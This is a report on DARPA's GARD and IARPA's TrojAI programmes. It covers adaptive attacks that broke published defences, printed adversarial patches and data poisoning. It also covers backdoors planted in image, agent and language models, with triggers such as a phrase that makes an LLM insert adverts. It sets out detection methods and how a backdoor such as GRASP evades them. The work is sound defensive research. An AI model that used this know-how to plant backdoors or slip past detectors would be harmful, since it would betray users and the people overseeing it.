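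Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is only hiding the gradient. Something is wrong with a gradient attack if random guessing finds adversarial examples that it misses, or if it sometimes fails even when it can change a picture without limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), published in the same month as DARPA's announcement, gave researchers a checklist for avoiding such mistakes.

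Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to nearly all. They still got past 13 defences, most of which had already been tested in this way.

One of these defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values are largest, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, much lower than adversarial training alone would have achieved.

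Another defence tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to a picture and measuring how the model's scores for each possible label change. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of them. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures until the model's scores matched those of an ordinary picture of something else, and the detector caught none. A third defence used so much randomness that it got 5–10% of unaltered pictures wrong on any one try. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the model made a mistake.

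These results created two difficulties for GARD. DARPA had told its teams to use only published attacks and not to invent new ones, but an attack tailored to a new defence can't already be in the literature. A team could probably follow this rule and still test its work properly, because Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences with familiar techniques after working out how to apply them. The second difficulty is harder to avoid, because Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Each one needs a person to study the defence, and a testbed that runs a library of attacks can't do this.

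### The tools

DARPA (2021) publicised a free collection of GARD tools in December 2021. Draper said in the Open Source Initiative interview that the two main tools are intended for different users.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library that existed before GARD. The programme paid to improve it, with IBM as a main contributor. A developer connects a trained model to ART, supplies some data and picks an attack. For an evasion attack, ART produces altered inputs, and the developer checks how many of them the model gets wrong. The library also covers poisoning and extraction attacks, and it contains defences that the developer can add and test.

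Armory, which Two Six Technologies helped to build, is for people who test systems, including systems bought from someone else. The tester supplies a model and its defence, then chooses a scenario, which sets the task and the attack. Armory runs the attack, usually with ART's code, and measures how well the defended model performs. Other teams can repeat the test under the same conditions.

Google Research contributed self-study exercises in how to test a defence properly. They contain plausible-looking defences that Google's researchers know to be broken, and users have to find out why each one fails.

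MITRE supplied a dataset of photographs called *APRICOT* (2019). Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues designed 60 adversarial patches for it, printed patterns meant to make an object detector report something that isn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places. A user runs a detector on the photographs and counts how often it reports the patch's intended object.

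### Results on physical patches

The APRICOT photographs gave a more realistic idea of the threat. Patches designed for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, produced the intended false object 50% of the time when Braunegg and colleagues pasted them into pictures by computer, but 17% of the time in the photographs.

The patches seem to have failed more because they were small than because of printing and poor lighting. In 333 of the 344 photographs of these patches, the patch filled less than a tenth of the picture. Pasted patches of that size had worked only 7% of the time. In the other 11 photographs, where the patch was larger, the attack worked every time. Eleven photographs is a small sample, but it suggests that an attacker who can get a patch close to the camera has a good chance of success.

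In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) tested a defence against patches, and credited only GARD for funding. A small neural network first marks the pixels it classifies as part of a patch. A second program then expands the marked area into a full square, in case the network missed part of the patch, and blacks out the square before the picture reaches the detector.

They measured performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. The table gives their results on everyday photographs with a patch 100 pixels square. The attacker ignores the defence in the ordinary attack, but designs the patch to beat the defence and the detector together in the adaptive attack.

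| Defence | No attack | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Smoothing the picture | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Compression and smoothing are nearly worthless once the attacker takes them into account, though they look like good defences before that. Segment and Complete loses only one point when the attacker adapts. Most of its strength comes from training its first stage against attacks on that stage. Without that training and the second stage, it scored 18.7 under adaptive attack.

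If this score stands in for accuracy in DARPA's formulas, the figure of merit is (44.0 − 14.4)/(49.0 − 14.4), or about 0.86, and the improvement over adversarial training is about 7. Those results would meet DARPA's Phase 2 goals for images but miss the final goal of 0.95. But the results come from the inventors' own tests, and the inventors of the 13 broken defences had also reported good results. Liu and colleagues used the strongest adaptive attack they could find, but someone else may find a stronger one.

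Their evidence on physical patches is thinner. They reported that the defence cut the attack success rate on APRICOT photographs from 7.97% to 2.17%. Of the 138 photographs tested, 11 fooled the detector without the defence and three with it. MITRE's volunteers had taken the photographs two years before the defence existed, so nobody had designed those patches to beat it.

The second stage is mathematically guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the first stage marks it accurately enough and the patch has one of the expected shapes and sizes. However, there is no guarantee that the first stage will be that accurate when someone is attacking it.

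### Results on poisoning

GARD also covered poisoning. Goldstein's group at Maryland published two important papers on the subject in 2020, while the programme was running, but it is unclear whether GARD funded either.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) made poisoning work on a much larger scale than Poison Frogs had. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and each picture pushes them in some direction. The researchers slightly altered a few correctly labelled pictures so that together they would push the parameters in the same direction as a mislabelled copy of the target. They could poison a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures, by altering 0.1% of them. Preparing the altered pictures took less than four hours on one graphics processor, and the researchers estimated that the MetaPoison method would have needed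 more than 500 days.

They also tried the attack on a Google service that trains models for customers, without knowing how the service worked internally. The attacker's label became the model's top answer in one of five runs and was among its top five answers in all of them.

Existing defences did badly. Software that looks for unusual training pictures did little better than guessing. Adding random noise during training, so that no single picture has much influence, helped. But reducing the attack success rate to below 15% this way lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

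In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that researchers had also been testing attacks too generously. When they reproduced the Poison Frogs attack under conditions like the original ones, it succeeded 92% of the time. The rate fell to 51% when they trained the model in a more usual way, using a different training algorithm and random flips and crops of the pictures. The success rate of a later attack fell from 88% to 19%. Geiping and colleagues ran their own method on the benchmark from this work, and it succeeded in 30–41% of trials on average, depending on the version, compared with about 1% for Poison Frogs.

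The published numbers probably overstated both how well defences worked and how dangerous some poisoning attacks were. A common benchmark corrects exaggerated claims about attacks fairly well, because an attack only has to work under the stated conditions. It is less useful for correcting claims about defences, because a defence also has to withstand attacks that nobody has added to the benchmark yet.

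### How close GARD came to its aim

On its *GARD* programme page, DARPA describes the aim as theoretical foundations for machine learning systems and defences against broad categories of attack. GARD fell well short of that aim. Segment and Complete is a good result, but it protects object detectors against only one category of attack, patches. Liu and colleagues found that it weakened as patches became harder to see, and it isn't designed for attacks that change every pixel slightly.

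In the Open Source Initiative interview, recorded the year before GARD's funding was due to end in 2024, Draper said that practice was ahead of theory and that there was "still a long way to go". Cryptographers can relate a key's length to the security it gives, but he said his field had no equivalent. He didn't expect anyone to find a single defence that would last forever. He hoped that when a new attack appeared, researchers would write a defence and distribute it quickly through ART.

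GARD did better on testing, where it produced tools that other people could use. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) covered the handover of GARD technology to the Pentagon's AI office. This was a useful achievement, though more modest than DARPA's original goal.

Language models have since made the original aim harder to meet. GARD treated text as optional, and its main attacks and defences involve changes of limited size, such as a small shift in each pixel or a patch covering part of a picture. Prompt injection has no such natural limit, because an attacker can write an email of any length in any words, so it is hard even to state what a guarantee against it would cover.

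NIST's view in 2025 was that defences against prompt injection give only partial protection, and in 2026 it advised continuing to monitor and update systems. Both positions are much closer to what Draper expected than to the lasting, general defences that DARPA asked for in 2019.

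## IARPA's TrojAI programme: how hidden backdoors were put to the test

IARPA's TrojAI programme began with a narrower aim than DARPA's GARD, whose teams tried to make models withstand attacks. At first, TrojAI sought software that could examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a backdoor. Testers can plant backdoors in some models and leave others clean, so they know the right answers. IARPA could therefore set a numerical target, and NIST could publish the teams' scores.

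### From a published attack to a programme

IARPA released a draft announcement for TrojAI in December 2018, the year after BadNets. Route Fifty's *Detecting Trojans in AI* (2018) reported that security staff could do little at the time to detect a backdoor. Companies commented on the draft, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). IARPA briefed bidders in February 2019, and the Army Research Office and IARPA jointly issued the final announcement in May.

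The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) explained why existing detectors were not good enough. Some needed the training data, and others needed an input that already contained the trigger. A third kind searched for a trigger at fixed pixels, but a sticker on a real sign can appear in different parts of the picture, at an angle or in poor light.

Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) released free software for producing backdoored models in bulk, described in *The TrojAI Software Framework*. They used it to make classifiers of handwritten digits, which they tested with Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector. For each answer a model can give, Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that pushes other pictures towards that answer. It reports a possible backdoor if the pattern for one answer is unusually small. It detected a problem only about 18% of the time.

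Work on TrojAI started in 2020. IARPA had planned a two-year programme, but in 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and included attempts to remove backdoors. The last test rounds took place in late 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describes the results (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026).

### What the buyer has to work with

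In the programme's threat model, meaning its assumptions about the attacker and the defender, the defender is an agency that has commissioned a model from a company, or downloaded one, and wants to know whether it is safe to use. The agency has the whole model, including the parameters, and perhaps a few ordinary inputs to try. It does not have the training data, a record of the training, a clean copy of the model for comparison or an example of the trigger.

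The Army Research Office also required detectors to work without human help and barred them from simply trying every possible trigger. They could not depend on knowing how the attacker had planted the backdoor, for instance by mislabelling pictures or editing the parameters directly.

This realistically describes someone who downloads a free model, but it leaves out customers who pay to query a model on a company's servers. They can't run these detectors because they don't have the model's parameters. The programme mostly left the protection of training data to others. The testers also skipped backdoors in a network's architecture, the way its layers are built and connected. Reese and colleagues argued that a buyer could find those fairly easily by comparing the model with published designs.

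### One round, from training to leaderboard

Round 1, in the summer of 2020, used traffic signs. NIST pasted invented signs onto road scenes, with varied weather and viewing angles, and trained models to sort the signs into five classes. It made 1,000 models for the teams to study, 100 for the test and 100 for a later check (the holdout set). The models were more than 99% accurate. These details come from NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* and the final report.

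Half of the models had a backdoor. To create it, NIST put a single-coloured polygon on some signs in the training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures. The polygon covered roughly 2–10% of the sign in some models and 16–24% in others. NIST also varied the share of poisoned pictures and used three network designs, to find out what made a backdoor hard to detect. None of these factors had a clear effect in Round 1.

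NIST then released the 1,000 training models with an answer key and some clean example pictures, and withheld the other 200 models. Each team used the public models to develop a detector and packed it into a container, a file that bundles a program with the other software it needs so that it runs in much the same way on any suitable computer.

Teams shared their containers with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's *Submission* describes how a server checked for new files every few minutes, copied each container to a virtual machine with no network connection, and ran it on one sealed model at a time. The detector had to output its estimated probability that the model had a backdoor. If it produced nothing, NIST counted the answer as 0.5. In Round 1, a team had 24 hours for all 100 models, or about 15 minutes each. NIST also suppressed the detector's logs during the real test, because a team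 could have used them to extract information about the sealed models.

The average score appeared on a public leaderboard, and a team could then change its detector and resubmit it, at one stage about every 12 hours. Because each score reveals a little about the test models, a team that keeps whatever changes improve its score may end up with a detector that works well on those 100 models and badly on others. NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

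### The target and the scores

The first main score was cross-entropy, which measures how good a set of probabilities is. Write $p$ for the detector's probability that a model has a backdoor, and let $y$ be 1 if it has one and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that model is

$$-\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

and lower is better. An answer of 0.9 scores 0.105 if the model has a backdoor and 2.303 if it is clean. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693.

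IARPA's target was a score halfway between guessing and perfect, or about 0.347 when half the models had backdoors. A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of 71% would just meet this target, which was well short of what a buyer would want before putting a model in a weapon or a car. The announcement also outlined later stages in which only 2% of models would have backdoors. In those stages, a detector that gave every model a 2% probability of having a backdoor would score 0.098, and the target was 0.049.

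Five containers met the Round 1 target on the test set, and NIST then ran them on the holdout set. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), three met the target again, with scores of 0.22, 0.23 and 0.28, while the other two scored 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively tuned their detectors to the test set. But with only 100 models, the margins of error were about 0.1, so the two failures could have been due to chance. Only one team, which had submitted two of the containers, clearly beat the target.

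Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose a detector is right about 92 models out of 100. If it is 99% confident every time, it scores 0.38 and misses the target. If it makes the same mistakes but is 92% confident every time, it scores 0.28 and passes. Teams therefore spent much time adjusting their probabilities, and many avoided extreme probabilities altogether.

The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the chance that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two models with backdoors get 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models get 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a model with a backdoor and a clean one, and three of those pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

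Reese and colleagues defended the change because they wanted to know whether a detector could tell the two kinds of model apart. That was a sensible choice for research, but it made the test less like the problem a buyer faces. A detector that scores every model with a backdoor at 0.003 and every clean model at 0.002 has a perfect ROC-AUC. But someone with a single model to check has nothing to rank it against, and needs to know what a score of 0.003 means.

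Repairs needed a different score. For these rounds, NIST gave teams models without revealing which had backdoors, and the teams returned versions they had tried to clean. NIST then tested each returned model on ordinary inputs and on inputs with the trigger. Write $S$ for the attack success rate and $A$ for accuracy on ordinary inputs:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

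If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19%, it has reduced that rate by 80%. If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the model has kept 90% of its original accuracy. The fidelity is the product of these two proportions, 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a model that was clean before the repair, NIST set the first term to 1, so the score measures only the repair's effect on accuracy.

For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This makes low fidelity scores hard to interpret, because MMLU questions have four options and a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets about 25% by guessing. If such a model scored 60% before the repair and no longer responds to the trigger, its fidelity is 0.42.

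### From traffic signs to language models

NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The largest had 9 billion parameters, and the smallest were simple networks with a few layers. Another 28,235 were left over because they missed the required accuracy or because the testers had made more than they needed.

| Task | Data sets | Models | Example of a backdoor |
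| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying images | 6 | 6,790 | A coloured polygon changes how the model reads a sign |
| Finding objects in images | 2 | 918 | A patch on a zebra makes the model miss that zebra |
| Older language tasks, such as judging a review's tone | 6 | 6,882 | A word or phrase changes the answer |
| Moving an agent through a simulated world | 4 | 1,912 | A cross-shaped pattern of lava makes the agent walk into it |
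| Cyber security, such as spotting malicious PDFs | 6 | 2,568 | Chosen features make a malicious file pass as harmless |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement to its answer |

The triggers also became harder to find. A trigger might work only on one class of sign, only in one position or only in one colour. Some models had up to four triggers. The testers also used photo filters, such as a sepia tone over the whole picture, because many detectors assume that a trigger is a compact patch.

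The lava pattern also made the attack more realistic than in earlier tests. In the first of these simulated worlds, the testers activated the backdoor by altering the numbers that the agent received as its view of the world, but a real attacker could rarely tamper with the signal between a sensor and a model. In a later version, lava squares were placed at random, so the cross that triggered the backdoor could appear by chance but seldom did. An attacker would only have to arrange the agent's surroundings.

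The testers had the most trouble with language models. In an early round, they trained models to respond to fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The models saw the phrase so often in training that, given the word "mercury", they would supply the other two words, so a detector could find the trigger by having the model generate text. The testers then moved to backdoors that changed the meaning of an answer, such as the advertisements, where the model had learned to write new adverts to suit the user's question.

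The 194 large language models make up 1% of the total but a quarter of the stored data. Training each one from scratch was also too expensive, so the testers trained existing models a little further. This makes a backdoor easier to find for anyone who has the original model, because most of the parameters have hardly changed.

The language-model tests were also much smaller, so the programme's evidence is weakest for the kind of model that people now use most. One detection round had 12 sealed models and another had 136, and neither had a holdout set. If six of the 12 had backdoors, one badly judged model could lower a perfect ROC-AUC to 0.83.

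### Ordinary errors that look like backdoors

A fault counts as a backdoor only if somebody planted it, but a detector can examine only the finished model. A poorly trained model that often mistakes one kind of sign for another may therefore look as if it has a backdoor, even though nobody planted one.

Adversarial examples are a more stubborn problem. As the APRICOT photographs showed, a printed patch can fool a model that nobody has tampered with. A detector that searches for a patch that changes the model's answers will sometimes find one in a clean model. The Army Research Office expected such false positives from the start and planned several ways to reduce them:

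- NIST trained models to high accuracy, so that fewer of them had large ordinary errors.
- Triggers had a minimum size and had to work from different angles and in different light. In the first round they also had to produce the same wrong answer for every class. Adversarial patches can do all this too, but fewer of them do.
- Where possible, NIST used adversarial training, which makes accidental weaknesses rarer without removing a planted backdoor.

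These measures weren't enough at first. In October 2020 the programme moved on from Round 2, partly because of concern about false positives. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, told participants that the new models were the same as those in Round 2 except for adversarial training. NIST used two adversarial training methods, at varying strengths, to find out how the training affected detection. The test set also grew to 288 models.

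False positives remained a problem throughout the programme, and teams had to write filters to remove them. Some of them arguably shouldn't count as mistakes. If a clean model has a weakness that a simple patch can exploit, an attacker who finds it doesn't need to plant a backdoor, and a buyer would probably want to know about it.

A software bug led NIST to label four training models and two test models in Round 1 as having backdoors when they had no trigger. With two wrong labels in 100, a detector that correctly judged every test model with 99% confidence would have had a cross-entropy loss of 0.10 instead of 0.01.

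### What sealed tests and public data bought

The sealed tests fixed the most obvious weakness in the evidence for defences such as Segment and Complete, which their inventors had tested themselves. TrojAI teams could not look at the test models, adjust a detector for each one or leave out bad results. Containers also made the tests repeatable. When Round 3 opened, NIST automatically tested every container that teams were still sharing against the new models, and the testers later used old submissions in experiments that nobody had planned when the teams wrote them.

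This approach required extra engineering. Research code often needs its author on hand to fix it, and a team whose container crashed had to upload a new one and wait for the server to find it. NIST had to run unfamiliar programs safely on government computers.

NIST had publicly released more than 14,000 models by September 2023, according to its *The Challenge to Detect Stealthy Attacks Against AI Data* (2023). University groups that could not afford to train thousands of models could download these and test their ideas on them. Reese and colleagues wrote that the data sets had become a standard in AI safety research.

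NIST warns on its *Results* page that the scores apply only to the data set tested and do not measure a detector's general quality. One reason for caution is that about half the models had backdoors, which is surely a far larger share than a buyer would meet. If half of 1,000 models had backdoors, a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models would flag 500, and 450 of those would really have one. If only 20 of the 1,000 had backdoors, it would flag 116 and be right about 18. IARPA's original plan included tests with a low share of backdoored models, but the final data sets as a whole stayed close to an even split.

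IARPA also wanted outsiders to take part. Anyone could register for the leaderboard, and in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), programme manager Kristopher Reese was still inviting other researchers to submit their methods. Two years later, Reese and colleagues acknowledged that they had hoped for more outside involvement. A snapshot of the leaderboard for repairing language models shows only seven entries, including NIST's own example and several from the contracted teams.

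People were interested in the subject. *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (mmazeika, 2023), the page for a separate competition with $30,000 in prizes, lists between 121 and 188 participants for each of three subtracks. Those figures may include people who signed up and did little, so they aren't directly comparable with leaderboard entries. TrojAI's rules probably put people off, because a team needed a contact at an institution and its software had to meet NIST's technical requirements before it could get an official score.

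The competition also addressed backdoors built specifically to escape detection, a problem that TrojAI had largely set aside. Song, Poovendran and colleagues organised the Trojan Detection Challenge because few researchers had studied such backdoors. The Army Research Office had told TrojAI's teams not to develop them, though testers could use any published by others. The record of adaptive attacks on other defences suggests that this was a serious omission. An attacker could download NIST's public models, train a detector on them, and keep adjusting a backdoor until the detector missed it. Reese and colleagues listed defences against more sophisticated backdoors as future work.

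## What TrojAI found about detecting and removing backdoors

Most of TrojAI's successful detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model many times to search for a change to its inputs that acts like a trigger. Reese and colleagues considered trigger inversion arguably the more successful method in the test rounds, especially once the models became larger.

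### Weight analysis

A neural network keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, and planting a backdoor changes some of those numbers. A weight-analysis detector reduces each table to a list of statistics. A small classifier learns which statistics go with a backdoor by training on models already labelled "clean" or "backdoored".

The International Computer Science Institute's team used simple statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread of the weights in each table. It also used singular values, which measure how strongly a layer amplifies different patterns in its input. Other detectors measured how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly.

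A team at the University of California, San Diego, looked for backdoors with a single statistic, the sum of the weights for each possible answer in a classifier's last layer. A backdoored model has to give the attacker's answer to any picture that contains the trigger, so the weights for that answer must respond to an unusually wide range of features, and large positive weights build up. The detector therefore looks for an answer whose sum is an outlier. If the sums for a five-answer sign classifier are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 6.5, the fifth answer is suspicious.

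*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector that uses a model's weights directly instead of summary statistics. The detector selects the roughly 1,000 weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, multiplies each by a learned number, and converts the total into a probability that the model is backdoored. This works well if all the models started as copies of one published model, because the detector can then subtract the published weights, leaving only the changes from later training.

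Models trained from scratch are harder to compare. Swapping two neurons and their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but moves its weights around, so the 5,000th weight in one model may not correspond to the 5,000th in another. One remedy is to sort each table's weights by size. In tests on another competition's models, sorting raised the detector's ROC-AUC (AUC for short) from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of traffic signs. But sorting discards the weights' positions, which were informative in one group of TrojAI's road-sign models. Sorting lowered the AUC for that group from 1.0 to 0.80.

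Weight analysis is usually fast. In most rounds, the International Computer Science Institute's detector processed all the models in less than an hour, though one object-detection round took 34 hours. The method's main weakness is that the signal fades as models grow. A small network needs large changes to a few weights to hold a backdoor, while a large one can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. A large network doing a simple task also has spare capacity, and random variation in the unused weights can hide the backdoor. Larger models also provide more features, but the detector has no more labelled models to learn from. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as models grew, but cautioned that differences in network design might explain part of the decline.

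Even when weight analysis works well, it gives a buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor. It doesn't reveal the trigger, so the buyer has no trigger to test or show the supplier.

### Trigger inversion

The classic form of trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse introduced, looks for a small patch that makes a model give the same answer to every picture. For each possible answer $t$, it solves

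$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_x \text{loss}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

- $f$ is the model, and $x$ runs over a few clean pictures.
- $\Delta$ is the pattern, a full-sized picture from which the search takes the patch.
- $m$ is the mask. It has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel: 0 keeps the original pixel, and 1 replaces it with the pattern's.
- $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.
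- $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers.
- $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises a large patch.

The loss is small when the model answers $t$, so the search looks for the smallest patch that produces this answer on all the pictures. It uses gradients, as an evasion attack does, but changes the patch's mask and pattern rather than a single picture.

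The detector then compares the patches for different answers. Suppose it takes a patch of about 400 pixels to make the model label every sign a "stop sign", a "yield sign" or a "no entry sign", but only 30 pixels to make it label every sign a "speed limit sign". The model probably has a backdoor, because someone seems to have trained it to give that answer when it sees a small pattern.

Searching for a patch for every possible answer takes a long time. Purdue University's K-Arm repeatedly chooses which answer to work on next, favouring those whose patches are small or shrinking fast, which cut scanning time by 62–99%. It still spends some time on unpromising answers. In one backdoored model, the patch for the attacker's answer remained larger than many others until the fifth round of searching, so a detector that dropped answers with large patches early on would have missed the backdoor.

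Object detectors are even slower to scan, because a trigger might affect any of the many boxes where the model looks for an object. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but TrojAI allowed 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by focusing on the boxes that responded most to an early version of the trigger patch.

The formula also assumes that the trigger is small, so the search tends to miss triggers such as sepia filters. Several teams extended the method to look for other kinds of change, but every extension needs some assumption about what a trigger looks like.

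An attacker can also design a backdoor to defeat the search. The Army Research Office had told TrojAI's teams not to develop evasive backdoors, but Reese and colleagues describe one, GRASP, among the teams' work. GRASP changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that following the gradient no longer leads to the trigger. It got past gradient-based detectors without making the backdoor less effective.

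### Searching for triggers in text

A search cannot follow a gradient directly in text as it can in images, because it can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is no word one-hundredth of the way from "mercury" to "laboratory".

Purdue's team avoided this problem by letting the search use mixtures of words. The unknown trigger word starts as a mixture of the whole vocabulary, perhaps 2% "mercury", 1% "laboratory" and so on, adding up to 100%. The model receives the words' internal representations blended in those proportions. The proportions can change smoothly, so the search can use a gradient again.

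But the best blend may not correspond to any real word. A detector called DBS deals with this by giving each word $i$ a score $z_i$ and calculating its proportion as

$$w_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Take two words with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their proportions are 73% and 27%, while at 0.1 the first word gets more than 99.9%. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on the wrong word. DBS starts with broad blends and lowers the temperature as it goes, adjusting it along the way, until one word dominates.

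PICCOLO, another Purdue detector, looks for words that seem likely to be part of a trigger rather than trying to recover the exact trigger. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of those words. PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models and came first in two TrojAI rounds.

For large language models, the same team searched for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If an attacker trains it to produce a fixed sentence, it learns that each token in the sentence strongly predicts the next, so it tends to complete the sentence when given the first token, even without the trigger. The team's detector, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a response to a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuations. If one is suspiciously predictable,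 BAIT reports a backdoor.

BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods that the team adapted to the task. BAIT needs only a model's outputs and their probabilities, so the team could also try it on three OpenAI models without having their weights. However, BAIT relies on the backdoor producing a fixed response, and a backdoor that makes a model write a new advertisement for each user has no single sentence to find.

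### Scores by task

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in nine rounds.

| Task | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying road signs | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Moving through a simulated world | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
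| The same, with lava placed at random | August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions | August 2023 | 0.97 | None listed |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | None listed | 1.00 |

The last column overstates how well trigger inversion worked, because some of its scores come from detectors that don't reconstruct a trigger. In the simulated worlds, for example, SRI International's detector measured how each part of an agent's view affected its choices. Clean agents had learned to avoid lava, but nothing in a backdoored agent's view made it less likely to walk into lava.

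The two object-detection rounds show that weight analysis struggles when the labelled models are less like the sealed ones. The 2022 round used two network designs and one data set, so the labelled and sealed models closely resembled each other. The 2023 round mixed several data sets and designs, and the score for weight analysis fell to 0.75, while ODSCAN still scored 0.93.

A detector with a fairly good AUC can also give badly calibrated probabilities. In the network-traffic round, the weight-analysis detector with an AUC of 0.72 had a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

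NIST and its partners also studied why detectors succeeded or failed. They took detectors from three image rounds and ran each one on the models from the other two. Many did well only on the round they were built for, although later detectors from one Purdue-led team did better on other rounds. NIST and its partners also checked one round for overfitting. Detectors in that round often did better on the public models than on the sealed ones, but about as well on the holdout models as on the test models, which suggests that teams had not learned much about the test set by resubmitting.

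Many detectors were much more sensitive to changes in training settings, including the size of the training steps and the number of passes through the data, than to changes in the network design or source data. This is worrying because an attacker who trains the model chooses these settings. But the evidence is thin, since in one round the testers had about 300 models to analyse and the settings allowed about 900 million combinations.

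Combining detectors improved results, and combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team, probably because different methods make different mistakes. The gains were clear on the test models but less consistent on the holdout models.

### A perfect score on 12 language models

The April 2024 round used versions of Meta's Llama 2 language model with 7 billion parameters. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists two models for teams to study and 12 for the test. Four teams' detectors had an AUC of 1.0, meaning they ranked every backdoored model above every clean one.

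This was very unlikely to be luck. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the share of backdoored models only as "a known percentage", but suppose it was half. There are

$$\binom{12}{6}=924$$

ways to choose which six models come top, and only one is right, so a random ranking would be perfect once in 924 tries. Teams could submit more than once, and 100 random submissions would have about a 10% chance of including a perfect one. But four teams managed it, and BAIT did so again on its first attempt at a revised version of the round.

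The result is much weaker evidence of how often these detectors would fail in general. A detector that misses 30% of backdoors would catch all six backdoored models about 12% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would clear all six clean ones 53% of the time. The models all shared a base model, and the backdoored ones had the same simple kind of backdoor, in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. For comparison, NIST had used 504 test models in a language round in March 2021.

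The official round included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then ran each team's best detector on 12 other models whose triggers all fell short of this. The four detectors that had been perfect now gave very different results, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

The fall from 1.0 to about 0.5 is too large to be due to chance, even with so few models, but its exact size is uncertain. If the testers compared these 12 models with six clean ones, about two-thirds of random rankings would score between 0.35 and 0.65, so a weak detector would be hard to distinguish from random guessing.

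Unreliable backdoors are a realistic threat. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can keep trying, or who targets a product with many users, may not need a more reliable trigger.

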